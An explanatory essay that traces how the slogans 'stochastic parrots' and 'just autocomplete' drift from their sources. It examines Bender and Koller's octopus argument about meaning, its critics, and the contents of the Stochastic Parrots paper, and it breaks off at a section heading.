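# How "stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete" drifted from the arguments behind them

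## Language models, the two slogans, and how to judge a retelling

"Stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete" are descriptions of language models, the computer systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who use either phrase usually mean that these systems produce fluent text without understanding any of it. Each phrase has a longer and narrower argument behind it, which people who repeat the phrase often leave out. The argument behind "stochastic parrots" concerns what a system can learn from text alone, and the one behind "just autocomplete" concerns what follows from training a system to predict. To judge whether the claims changed as they were repeated, a reader needs to know roughly what a language model is and have a way to compare a claim with its retelling.

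### How a language model produces text

A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to pieces of text, called tokens, given the text around them. A token is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the neighbouring space attached, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

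Their running example is the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your", and the small remainder goes to "that". This is simplified, since a real model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, and most of them get close to zero. To write text, a program picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the opening, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A chat assistant writes an answer of several paragraphs by repeating this loop until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

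The probabilities come from training the model on next-token prediction. Developers feed the model a huge amount of text, have it predict each token from the ones before, and after each prediction adjust the numbers inside the network so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a parlour game in which a player guesses a passage word by word and learns the right word after every miss. Nobody gives the model a grammar or a list of facts, but some words are hard to predict without something like a fact. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". They conclude that models acquire knowledge of language, of concepts and of the world through prediction alone. Not everyone would call this "knowledge", and much of the quarrel over the slogans is about words like that.

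The term "language model" has a technical sense and an everyday one. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines it by the training task, which is predicting a token from either the preceding text or the text on both sides. That definition includes systems that fill gaps and never hold a conversation. In everyday speech, the term often means the whole product, an assistant that chats and carries out tasks. Jurafsky and Martin separate the two senses on the first page of their definition. The distinction matters because readers may learn very little about a particular assistant from a statement that is true of every system trained on prediction.

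### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict the next token in text and has had no further training. It continues text, and a likely continuation of a request is often not a response to it. In one early case that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it completed the English sentence as "The small dog crossed the road."

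The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a similar test in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an opinion column against the slogans for The Argument. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an old and small model, and got an invented fragment about a president who resigned under fire. The test is vivid but a little unfair to base models, as Piper partly concedes, because a model that weak would produce nonsense under most conditions. A good base model can also answer questions when the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. For example, if the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a probable next token and "Darwin" a probable one after it.

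Post-training is the later training that changes what the model tends to write. Developers first train the base model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. Then people, or another model, choose the better of two candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the chosen kind. Many developers also train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. After post-training, the model will usually translate "the small dog" when asked.

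Post-training doesn't change the writing loop. An assistant still produces a probability for each possible next token, and a program still picks one. People can therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether an assistant "is" a next-token predictor. Jurafsky and Martin are describing the loop when they write that answering a question or following an instruction is "all just predicting tokens". Piper denies that ChatGPT and its rivals are "simply next-token predictors" because she is referring to their post-training.

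### What listeners hear in the slogans

A slogan here means a short phrase repeated without the definitions, conditions and reasons that came with the original claim. Both phrases work well as slogans because people can take a message from the ordinary meanings of their words. "Stochastic" means based on probability. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* points out that "parrot" has for centuries meant a person who repeats words without understanding them. Bender and colleagues used "stochastic parrots" within an argument about the risks of ever larger models, but a listener who has never heard of their paper can still take from the phrase an accusation that the system copies without knowing what it is copying.

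"Autocomplete" brings to mind the row of suggested words above a phone keyboard. Variants include "spicy autocomplete", "fancy autocomplete" and "word guessing program". The listener knows that phone keyboards are useful but rather stupid, and infers that a system that is "just" a larger one must be rather stupid too, whatever it seems to do.

According to Piper, readers go further and take these phrases as grounds to dismiss both the promises of technology companies and the warnings of people who fear that AI systems might act against human interests. She borrows the philosopher Joseph Heath's term "highbrow misinformation" for statements that are misleading but rarely literally false. Her column is a polemic and cites no survey of readers, so it is evidence of how one informed critic hears the slogans. Still, readers could plausibly draw the inference she describes from the ordinary meaning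 of the words.

When Jurafsky and Martin write that it is all just predicting tokens, they mean that one simple operation is enough for many tasks, which they find remarkable. In the slogan "just autocomplete", "just" means "nothing more than", which encourages listeners to lower their estimate of what the system can do.

Some writers compare language models to autocomplete and keep the qualifications. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for beginners by Bergstrom and West, says that language models are fundamentally autocomplete systems like those on a phone, but immediately adds that they are vastly more powerful. It also says that a chatbot that only predicted text could not simulate conversation so well, because training on human feedback also shapes its answers. The lesson ends by strongly warning readers not to let the impressive results persuade them that the models understand human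 experience or can reason logically. That warning is disputable, and the part about reasoning in particular needs more support than a description of the training. Still, the lesson makes clear what the comparison covers, which a student who remembers only the title will miss.

### Drift, compression and revision

Drift is a change in a claim's meaning as people repeat it, with no argument given for the change. As in the game of telephone, where players whisper a sentence along a line, the change can happen without anyone intending it. Unlike the players, though, anyone repeating a published claim could go back and read the original.

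A summary that leaves things out is fair compression rather than drift if the original supports every conclusion a reader would draw from the summary alone. Openly arguing for a new claim isn't drift either. An author who writes "I once said this only of small models, and here is why I now think it holds for large ones" has revised the claim, and readers can examine the reasons.

A claim that has drifted may still be true, but it has lost the support of the argument it came from and needs support of its own. Opponents can cause drift as easily as supporters, since a critic who restates a claim in a more sweeping form makes it easier to refute. If the original authors used blanket wording themselves, someone who repeats it has reported them correctly.

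Changes of this kind are common when scientific findings reach the public. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired some 800 findings from papers in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science with sentences from news articles or tweets that reported them. Raters with a degree in the field or a related one compared the two. The report was more general than the paper in about half of the pairs (67% for tweets and 43% for news). In one pair, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a statement about parents and kids, and a correlation became a possible cause.

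Wührl and colleagues removed pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so the true share across all reporting is probably lower than these figures suggest. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Their agreement score on generality was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the computer science findings, 43% became more general and 30% became less general. The study gives good reason to look for drift, but it doesn't show whether any particular retelling has drifted.

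### Five questions for comparing a retelling with its source

Wührl and colleagues' categories include how general and how certain a finding is. An argument also has key terms, whose meaning can change, and a conclusion it is meant to support. Five questions cover all of these.

1. **Which systems is it about?** A claim may concern base models, post-trained assistants, everything trained on prediction, or AI as a whole.
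2. **Under what condition?** "A system that learns from text alone" is a condition, and one that a system trained on images as well does not meet.
3. **In what sense of the key words?** "Understand" can mean connecting words with things outside language, or handling information well enough to use it. A system might do one without the other.
4. **How strongly?** "Cannot", "does not" and "there is little evidence that it does" are three claims of very different strength.
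5. **To support what conclusion?** The same premise might serve a plea for caution in reading a system's output, or a case for ignoring the technology altogether.

If someone repeating a claim answers one of these questions differently from the original, that is a sign of drift when they give no reason for the difference and it would change what a listener could infer. Sensible readers will disagree about borderline cases.

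An invented example shows how to apply the questions. A swimming instructor writes to parents, "After only two lessons, I expect most children in the Tuesday beginners' group cannot yet swim, by which I mean cross the pool without help. Please stay at the poolside." A week later, a neighbour passes this on as, "Children who take lessons there can't swim. Don't waste your money."

| Question | The instructor's note | The neighbour's version |
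|---|---|---|
| Which children? | Most of the Tuesday beginners' group | All children who take lessons there |
| Under what condition? | After two lessons | None |
| In what sense of "swim"? | Cross the pool without help | Swim at all, as most listeners would take it |
| How strongly? | "I expect" | A flat statement |
| To support what conclusion? | Parents should stay at the poolside | The lessons are a waste of money |

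In both versions, the children can't swim, and the neighbour could defend the retelling by quoting the instructor. But all five answers have changed. A fair short version would have been "Most of the Tuesday beginners probably can't cross the pool on their own yet, so stay close." It omits the number of lessons, but "beginners" and "yet" preserve the point. If the neighbour had instead watched every class for a year, found that hardly any child could cross the pool by the end, and said so, that would have been a new claim with its own evidence. The lessons may be poor, but the instructor's note gives no reason to think so.

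Suppose the pool manager, annoyed by the rumour, films a pupil from the advanced class swimming a length. The film refutes the neighbour, whose claim was about all the children, but it doesn't help decide whether parents of the Tuesday beginners should stay at the poolside.

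## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

In the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), linguist Emily Bender and computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. Bender later co-wrote the 2021 paper that coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" and drew on this argument.

Bender and Koller objected to colleagues' claims that language models understand language. Researchers wrote, for instance, that they had trained BERT, a gap-filling language model, so that it "understands sentence relationships", and the popular press used similar wording. Bender and Koller call this a gross overclaim if "understands" means what it means for people, and say that anyone using the word in a more technical sense should define it. They then define their own terms, and their argument depends heavily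 on those definitions.

### Form, meaning and understanding

Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to get across. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of all expressions in a language and I is the set of all communicative intents. The relation contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. One expression can be paired with many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint about the heating or a request to shut the window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent i from the expression e.

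Intents are always about something outside language. Often this is the physical world, but Bender and Koller also allow abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems, and hypothetical worlds in the speaker's mind. Some of their critics overlook these non-physical cases.

Bender and Koller distinguish the intent behind an utterance from its conventional meaning, which stays constant whenever people use the expression. If E is the set of expressions and S is the set of conventional meanings, a language such as English supplies a second relation, C ⊆ E × S. Bender and Koller take no position on what conventional meanings are, but they require each one to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects language to something outside language.

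A speaker with intent i picks an expression e whose conventional meaning s suits the purpose. The listener recovers s from e, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to work out i. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to infer that he should slip a hand inside his coat, because the conventional meaning of the words doesn't specify that pose.

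Like the 2021 paper, "Climbing towards NLU" defines a language model by its training task, as any system trained only on string prediction. The word "only" limits the argument considerably, because the definition excludes systems that are also trained on other tasks.

### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller don't number their premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
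2. A language model's training data consists only of form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal for a learner to work out how it relates to anything outside language.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to being definitions, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3. Premise 3 has to mean that a learner could not infer the intents from any amount of text, not just that the intents are missing from it. People can learn about things that are missing from their data. Nobody has seen the Earth's core, for example, but geologists know quite a lot about it from the way earthquake waves travel. Bender and Koller accept the stronger claim and say that the quantity of text makes no difference to their point.

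Part of the support offered for premise 3 comes from research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers whose caregivers name whatever the child is already looking at have larger vocabularies. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weak support for the premise. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so the Dutch children had more than form. That they still did not learn German suggests a need for interaction. A machine trained on text also takes in far more words than any child could hear, so it may not need to learn as children do.

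### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller support their argument mainly with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Bender and Koller then consider how O would do in three conversations.

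They expect O to do well in everyday small talk, even though it has learned from form alone. People make small talk mostly to keep each other company, so a reply only has to be coherent as text.

A then invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks how B's attempt went. O can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply, which may well satisfy A. Bender and Koller use this exchange to show that a reply can make sense to the reader even if the sender didn't mean anything by it. A assumes that whoever writes English has something to say, and she supplies the meaning herself.

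Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say O fails here because useful advice requires an accurate mapping from words to things, along with reasoning and creative thinking. The episode is meant to show that O's missing link with the world must eventually affect its behaviour. It is also the least controlled of the three, because a person with a perfect grasp of English might not know how to fight a bear with sticks.

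Their example using the programming language Java removes that complication. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees a compiler or what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program. In a companion example, a model has a large amount of English text and many photographs, but nothing connecting the two, and someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and patently unfair, and say that the unfairness is the point. Anyone who knew what the code or the English meant could do the task, which raises the question of what the training left out.

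Bender later wrote a version with a human in the octopus's place, which the blog post *trip to library* (Observational Epidemiology, 2025) reprints in part. In it, a person who knows no Thai and cannot read the script can use any book in the National Library of Thailand except those with illustrations. The example vividly conveys the appeal of premise 3, but a person's sense of being lost among Thai books is poor evidence about what a very different learner could extract from them.

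### What the argument leaves open

Bender and Koller write that the language modelling task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". This is a strong claim, but it applies only to systems trained purely on string prediction, and they say several times what it does not cover.

Bender and Koller write that large language models "may well end up being important components" of a full solution to language understanding, but they deny that the models of 2020 were nearly there. They grant that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that grammar and similarity between words reflect something about it. They consider this reflection of meaning in linguistic form incomplete but very useful in applications. They also say that a system whose text comes with photographs or other links to the world could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the added data represents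 communicative intent.

The argument also does not apply to a model that gets further training on a different kind of task, such as a reading comprehension test in which people have labeled how one passage relates to another. "Climbing towards NLU" lists dialogue records with notes on whether the communication succeeded among the promising sources of grounding. The human ratings used in post-training look rather like such notes. The argument as stated therefore covers base models and leaves open what an assistant might learn in post-training. A defender could fairly reply that ratings add little to a system that learned nearly everything else from text, but that would be a new argument about how much grounding is enough.

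### Objections to the definition of meaning

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute premise 1. They take the octopus test to assume that words get their meaning from reference, the connection to objects in the world, and they reply that many words don't. "Justice" has no object to point at. People also understand terms for things that don't exist, such as "aphid-sized accordion", or couldn't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the objects it refers to, since a stamp might be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These would all be stamps because of their role, which is that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter, and then the letter gets delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning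 lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn many of those relations from text.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Bender and Koller. They define meaning by communicative intent and allow intents about hypothetical worlds, so their account covers a person who talks about a tiny accordion that doesn't exist. But Piantadosi and Hill are right that Bender and Koller emphasize reference. When Bender and Koller explain what the octopus lacks, they say that it could not pick out the right object if someone laid several in front of it.

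Bender and Koller foresaw the objection that a network's internal representations might count as meaning. They answered that these representations have no interpretation outside language, and that defining meaning as links between words and more structure leaves out what language is for. Piantadosi and Hill, by contrast, think that structure of this kind is most of what people have too. Few of us can say what a force ultimately is, but we can use the equation that relates force to mass and acceleration, and nobody would call our thoughts about it meaningless. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept, but they agree that a text-only learner like the octopus is missing some things, such as what a coconut looks like.

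Each side can keep its own definition of meaning. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, the octopus may lack it, but if conceptual role is enough for some meaning, the octopus probably has some. Proving that models lack meaning in the first sense therefore doesn't show that they lack it in the second.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that a model's sentences have a kind of intended meaning because they come from structured internal states, and they think models probably do some implicit planning. This was mostly conjecture in 2022. Their argument also concerns whether a model means something by its own words, whereas "understanding" in the 2020 paper means recovering someone else's intent.

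Another reply is that reference matters but does not require each speaker to have had contact with the thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey paper, summarises the version by the researchers Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that we can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because we belong to a community in which these names have a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit reference in the same way. This bears on premise 3, since text would then carry the link with it. But a person who says "Peano" presumably intends to talk about whoever other people meant by the name, and whether a model can have such an intention is part of what the two sides dispute. Experts remain divided, and according to the same survey paper, about half of the language technology researchers polled in 2022 agreed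 that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Whether text carries enough signal

Other critics accept the definitions but dispute premise 3. Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, and call it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, but draw the opposite conclusion. They say it is a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts, and that mathematicians have shown one can sometimes rebuild the geometry of a complicated moving system from a record of one measurement over time. No such theorem covers language, but the comparison shows that calling text a projection doesn't settle the matter, and that intuition is a bad guide to what a learner can recover.

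In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what moved them, tried many wrong theories and eventually found better ones. Countless theories would also fit the octopus's data, but a learner that prefers simple theories can discard most of them. Machine learning researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias, and Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller didn't allow for it. He concludes only that he sees no clear reason why the octopus must fail. The analogy is weaker than it seems because the astronomers could see the things their theories were about. A simple theory of the messages might correctly describe every relation between the words "coconut" and "tree" without establishing what a coconut or a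 tree is.

The best treatment of how much would then be left to learn is *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay by the computer scientist Julian Michael that draws on discussions at the conference where the paper appeared. He points out that statistical models often recover things not recorded in their data. For example, a program could infer from daily ice cream sales that there are two kinds of day and how one tends to follow the other, without any record of the weather. Somebody would only have to tell it which kind is called "hot".

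Michael applies this to colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where each colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what the ends of the scales are like. It climbs ashore, and A shows it examples of both ends of each scale. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael finds it hard to deny that the octopus learned the word partly from the messages. He reports that Bender herself said in the conference chat that a learner with a small "toe hold" in the world could in principle get a long way by combining it with the patterns in language.

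If this is right, premise 3 survives in a weaker form. Text alone leaves out some necessary piece of meaning, so an octopus that never comes ashore still can't tell a coconut from a mango, but the missing piece might be small. Saying that a system lacks this piece is a much weaker claim than saying it has learned nothing about meaning, and the admission that BERT learned an incomplete reflection of meaning is already closer to the weaker claim.

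The Java example has a similar problem. Public code contains unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would give it partial grounding. Michael answers that no special equipment seems necessary, because when a model has read a test's function and input and the expected output comes next, predicting the next token amounts to running the function.

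Unit tests are a problem for Bender and Koller's argument whether they count as form or as grounding. If they are form, then form can carry a good deal of information about meaning, and premise 3 is doubtful. If they are grounding, then ordinary code from the internet is not pure form, and premise 2 is false of the data that developers actually use. Whether models trained on code learn what programs do is an empirical question.

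Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the unit test question. They imagine a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, but never sees the value itself. This is meant to give the learner more information than real text would. The learner succeeds if it can give every expression a representation that can be used to tell which expressions are equal in any context.

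Their first theorem is that the learner can always succeed in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that equals the target, and uses that string's position as the representation. Both "2+2" and "3+1" lead it to "4", so it can treat them as equal without knowing what four is.

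The other theorem allows values to depend on context. Each program in this family checks whether a visible number n is below a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. The learner cannot know whether M is 1,001, in which case the program prints "False" at n = 1,001, or infinite, in which case it prints "True". Trying more values only leaves the same uncertainty at a larger n, so no finite number of tries is enough.

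Merrill and colleagues present this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case, and it does prove that assertions are not always enough. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The result is also limited because it requires the learner to make no mistakes in any context, a standard no human speaker meets. And grounding in the form of running these programs and watching them print "True" or "False" wouldn't remove the obstacle, because the learner would still have only finite evidence about the hidden number.

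### Predictions about what models would do

Premises 1 to 3, if true, show that a language model lacks something, but not that anyone would notice. Bender and Koller add that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its words with the world. This is a prediction about behaviour, which they illustrate with OpenAI's GPT-2.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the octopus's problem. When told that a bear was coming and someone had only sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" An appendix gives five unselected completions of a longer prompt, in which a survivalist offers advice. The suggestions include punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. Bender and Koller attributed these responses to GPT-2 not knowing what the words mean.

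In a second appendix, they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". The answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation contained no number. They conclude that the sum exceeds GPT-2's "current capability", and they would say the same of "any pure LM" (language model). The word "current" leaves some doubt about how far ahead they were looking. But "any pure LM" reads most naturally as a claim about every system trained only on text, and a narrower claim would fit oddly with the paper's argument.

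The arithmetic forecast failed almost at once. Michael, writing the same month as the conference, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen had put such questions to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor and also a base model, and that it answered them correctly. Guerzhoy also counts the prediction as a mistake. The bear example is less clear. Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3, but only after some work on the prompt. The example was supposed to be about coping with something new, and Michael suspects that the model was roughly reproducing published advice on wildlife.

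Michael also questions whether GPT-2's failures were good evidence. The octopus is trained on the task it later faces, writing what B would write, whereas GPT-2 learned to continue web pages. A web page that opens with a man shouting about a bear is probably a story. A model could in principle contain the information needed to answer correctly and still produce a likelier continuation. He warns readers who dismiss a model's successes to be just as sceptical about its failures.

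Bender and Koller put different weight on the behavioural claim. According to Michael, Bender said in the conference chat that it didn't really matter whether the octopus could fool A, and that the story was meant to show what was missing from its input. Koller held that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had only seen form. Evidence could support his version but not refute it, because a model that passed a thousand tests might still fail another.

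Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because people constantly have new things to say. Without understanding meaning, they argue, it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if memorising were the only alternative to understanding, but a learner that generalises from patterns could answer messages it had never seen, as the octopus already does when it makes up new small talk.

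Some translation systems learn from text in each of two languages separately, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on translations, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that such a result could mean accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reply is available for arithmetic and any other task that a text-only model turns out to manage. This reply is consistent, and it protects the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning, but it leaves the argument with no grounds for predicting that a language model will be bad at translation, arithmetic or advice about bears.

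## What the Stochastic Parrots paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* includes Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, but only as a small part of the paper. Bender wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who is credited as Shmargaret Shmitchell. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and they ask what risks come with building ever larger models and how researchers might reduce them. In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender calls it a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments, so its evidence comes from the studies it cites.

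The paper became news three months before publication because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the ethical AI team. Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and on 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out. Fortune (2021) reports that Google insisted she had resigned. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, telling The National that she had violated its code of conduct and security policies.

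Bender and colleagues list models ranging from BERT, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Their main example of generated text comes from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. All of these models learned by predicting text, and researchers often trained them further for one task. The paper came out twenty months before ChatGPT and does not discuss assistants that were further trained on human ratings.

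The shares below are rough estimates by length, leaving out the references.

| Part of the paper | Share | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract and introduction | 10% | Overview |
| Section 2 | 10% | History and growth of language models |
| Section 3 | 9% | Environmental and financial cost |
| Section 4 | 25% | Training data |
| Section 5 | 6% | Misdirected research effort |
| Section 6 | 23% | Harms from generated text |
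| Section 7 | 12% | Recommendations |
| Conclusion | 4% | Costs, risks and a call for caution |

Bender and colleagues discuss understanding mostly in section 5 and the first part of section 6, which together make up roughly a seventh of the paper. The first part of section 6, about 8% of the text, introduces the phrase "stochastic parrot".

### Costs and training data

Bender and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Strubell and colleagues for the environmental impact. Training one large model, including an automated search through many network designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. A single training run of the smaller version of BERT needed about as much energy as a flight across America.

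Their main complaint is that the people harmed by large models' environmental effects are often not the people who benefit from the models. Climate change hits marginalised communities first, and Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The computing is also too expensive for most research groups. In one estimate, a gain of 0.1 on a standard translation score cost an extra $150,000. Bender and colleagues want researchers to report the environmental impact and expense of their models and to treat efficiency as part of a model's quality.

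"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues in its longest section that a very large collection of web text can be a poor sample of what people think. GPT-2's developers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. GPT-3's developers filtered the web for pages resembling those in GPT-2's training data. The makers of another large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also remove many pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Models learn prejudices from such data. BERT, for instance, associated more negative words with phrases about people with disabilities.

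Bender and colleagues call the underlying problem "documentation debt", meaning that developers gather more text than anyone could describe afterwards. They propose that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as the budget covers. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model understands anything, because a system that understood the text perfectly might still pick up the same prejudices from it.

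### The sentence about understanding in section 5

Section 5 is about how researchers spend their time. BERT had set records on tests of language understanding, and Bender and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers they sampled from leading conferences cited it. They worried that the race for higher scores was taking effort away from other methods and from languages with less text. In making this case, they write that "no actual language understanding is taking place in LM-driven approaches to these tasks". In the introduction, they write even more broadly that "LMs are not performing natural language understanding".

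Some of the later slogan's blanket wording is therefore in the original. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states in its introduction that language models don't understand language. Repeating only that claim is accurate but leaves out its purpose, which was to persuade researchers to describe the models' abilities carefully and to try other approaches.

Bender and colleagues say that removing misleading cues from the test data can demonstrate the lack of understanding, and they cite two experiments. The first, in Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), used a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the system has to choose between "Other search engines don't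 redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" often indicated the correct answer. It appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of the questions, and picking that option was right 61% of the time. When they hid the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two options, it still reached 71%. They then added a second version of each question, with the claim negated and the other option correct, so that no word in the options could favour one answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

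That is strong evidence about one model on one task. BERT had only 1,210 training examples, and a shortcut worked on many of them, so training did little to make it learn anything harder. The experiment doesn't show what BERT would have learned from better data.

The second experiment gives weaker support. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used a test in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained simple classifiers on random portions of the data, removed the examples these classifiers found easiest to predict, and repeated the process. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. But 62% is far above the 33% or so expected from guessing among three answers, even though the remaining questions were selected to be hard for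 RoBERTa. Training on the filtered examples, a third of the original set, also improved RoBERTa's results on several outside tests, which suggests that some of the problem was in the data.

Neither experiment tested GPT-3. Together they justify distrusting high scores on these tests, but they don't justify concluding that every system built on a language model took the tests without understanding anything.

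Bender and colleagues also restate Bender and Koller's argument in two sentences, leaving out the concession that BERT had probably learned something about meaning. The argument also fits this case badly, because BERT usually had further training on human-labelled examples to take these tests, and Bender and Koller had explicitly excluded systems with such training from their claim. So for the systems section 5 mostly discusses, the flat denial rests on the two experiments.

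### Harms and recommendations

The harms in section 6 start when readers mistake a model's text for the words of someone accountable for them. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, fluently enough to hide the error. Bender and colleagues also expect models to repeat slurs and stereotypes, which may hurt readers and end up in the training data of later models. They add that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make potential recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people.

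These examples differ in how much they depend on a lack of understanding. A system that understood the greeting would probably have translated it correctly, but understanding extremist recruitment could help a system write more persuasive posts. Bender and colleagues also warn that users can extract personal information from a model's training data, a risk they say does not depend on how coherent its text seems.

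Bender and colleagues' recommendations are mostly about planning. They say that before building a model, researchers should weigh its cost, choose and document its data, and consult the people it might harm. They also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They want more research into how models achieve their results and less attention to leaderboards. In the conclusion, they add that applications that believably imitate humans risk causing extreme harm.

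"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not recommend abandoning language models. It considers what would be lost if the field stopped building larger ones. Its example is automatic captions for deaf people, which had improved partly thanks to language models. It suggests looking for other ways to improve captions and, if large models prove necessary, keeping them for that purpose while limiting the harm from "LMs used as stochastic parrots", perhaps by watermarking generated text. Here "stochastic parrots" describes one use of a language model, generating text for people to read, whereas in the better-known passage in section 6 it describes what a language model is.

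### The passage that introduces the phrase

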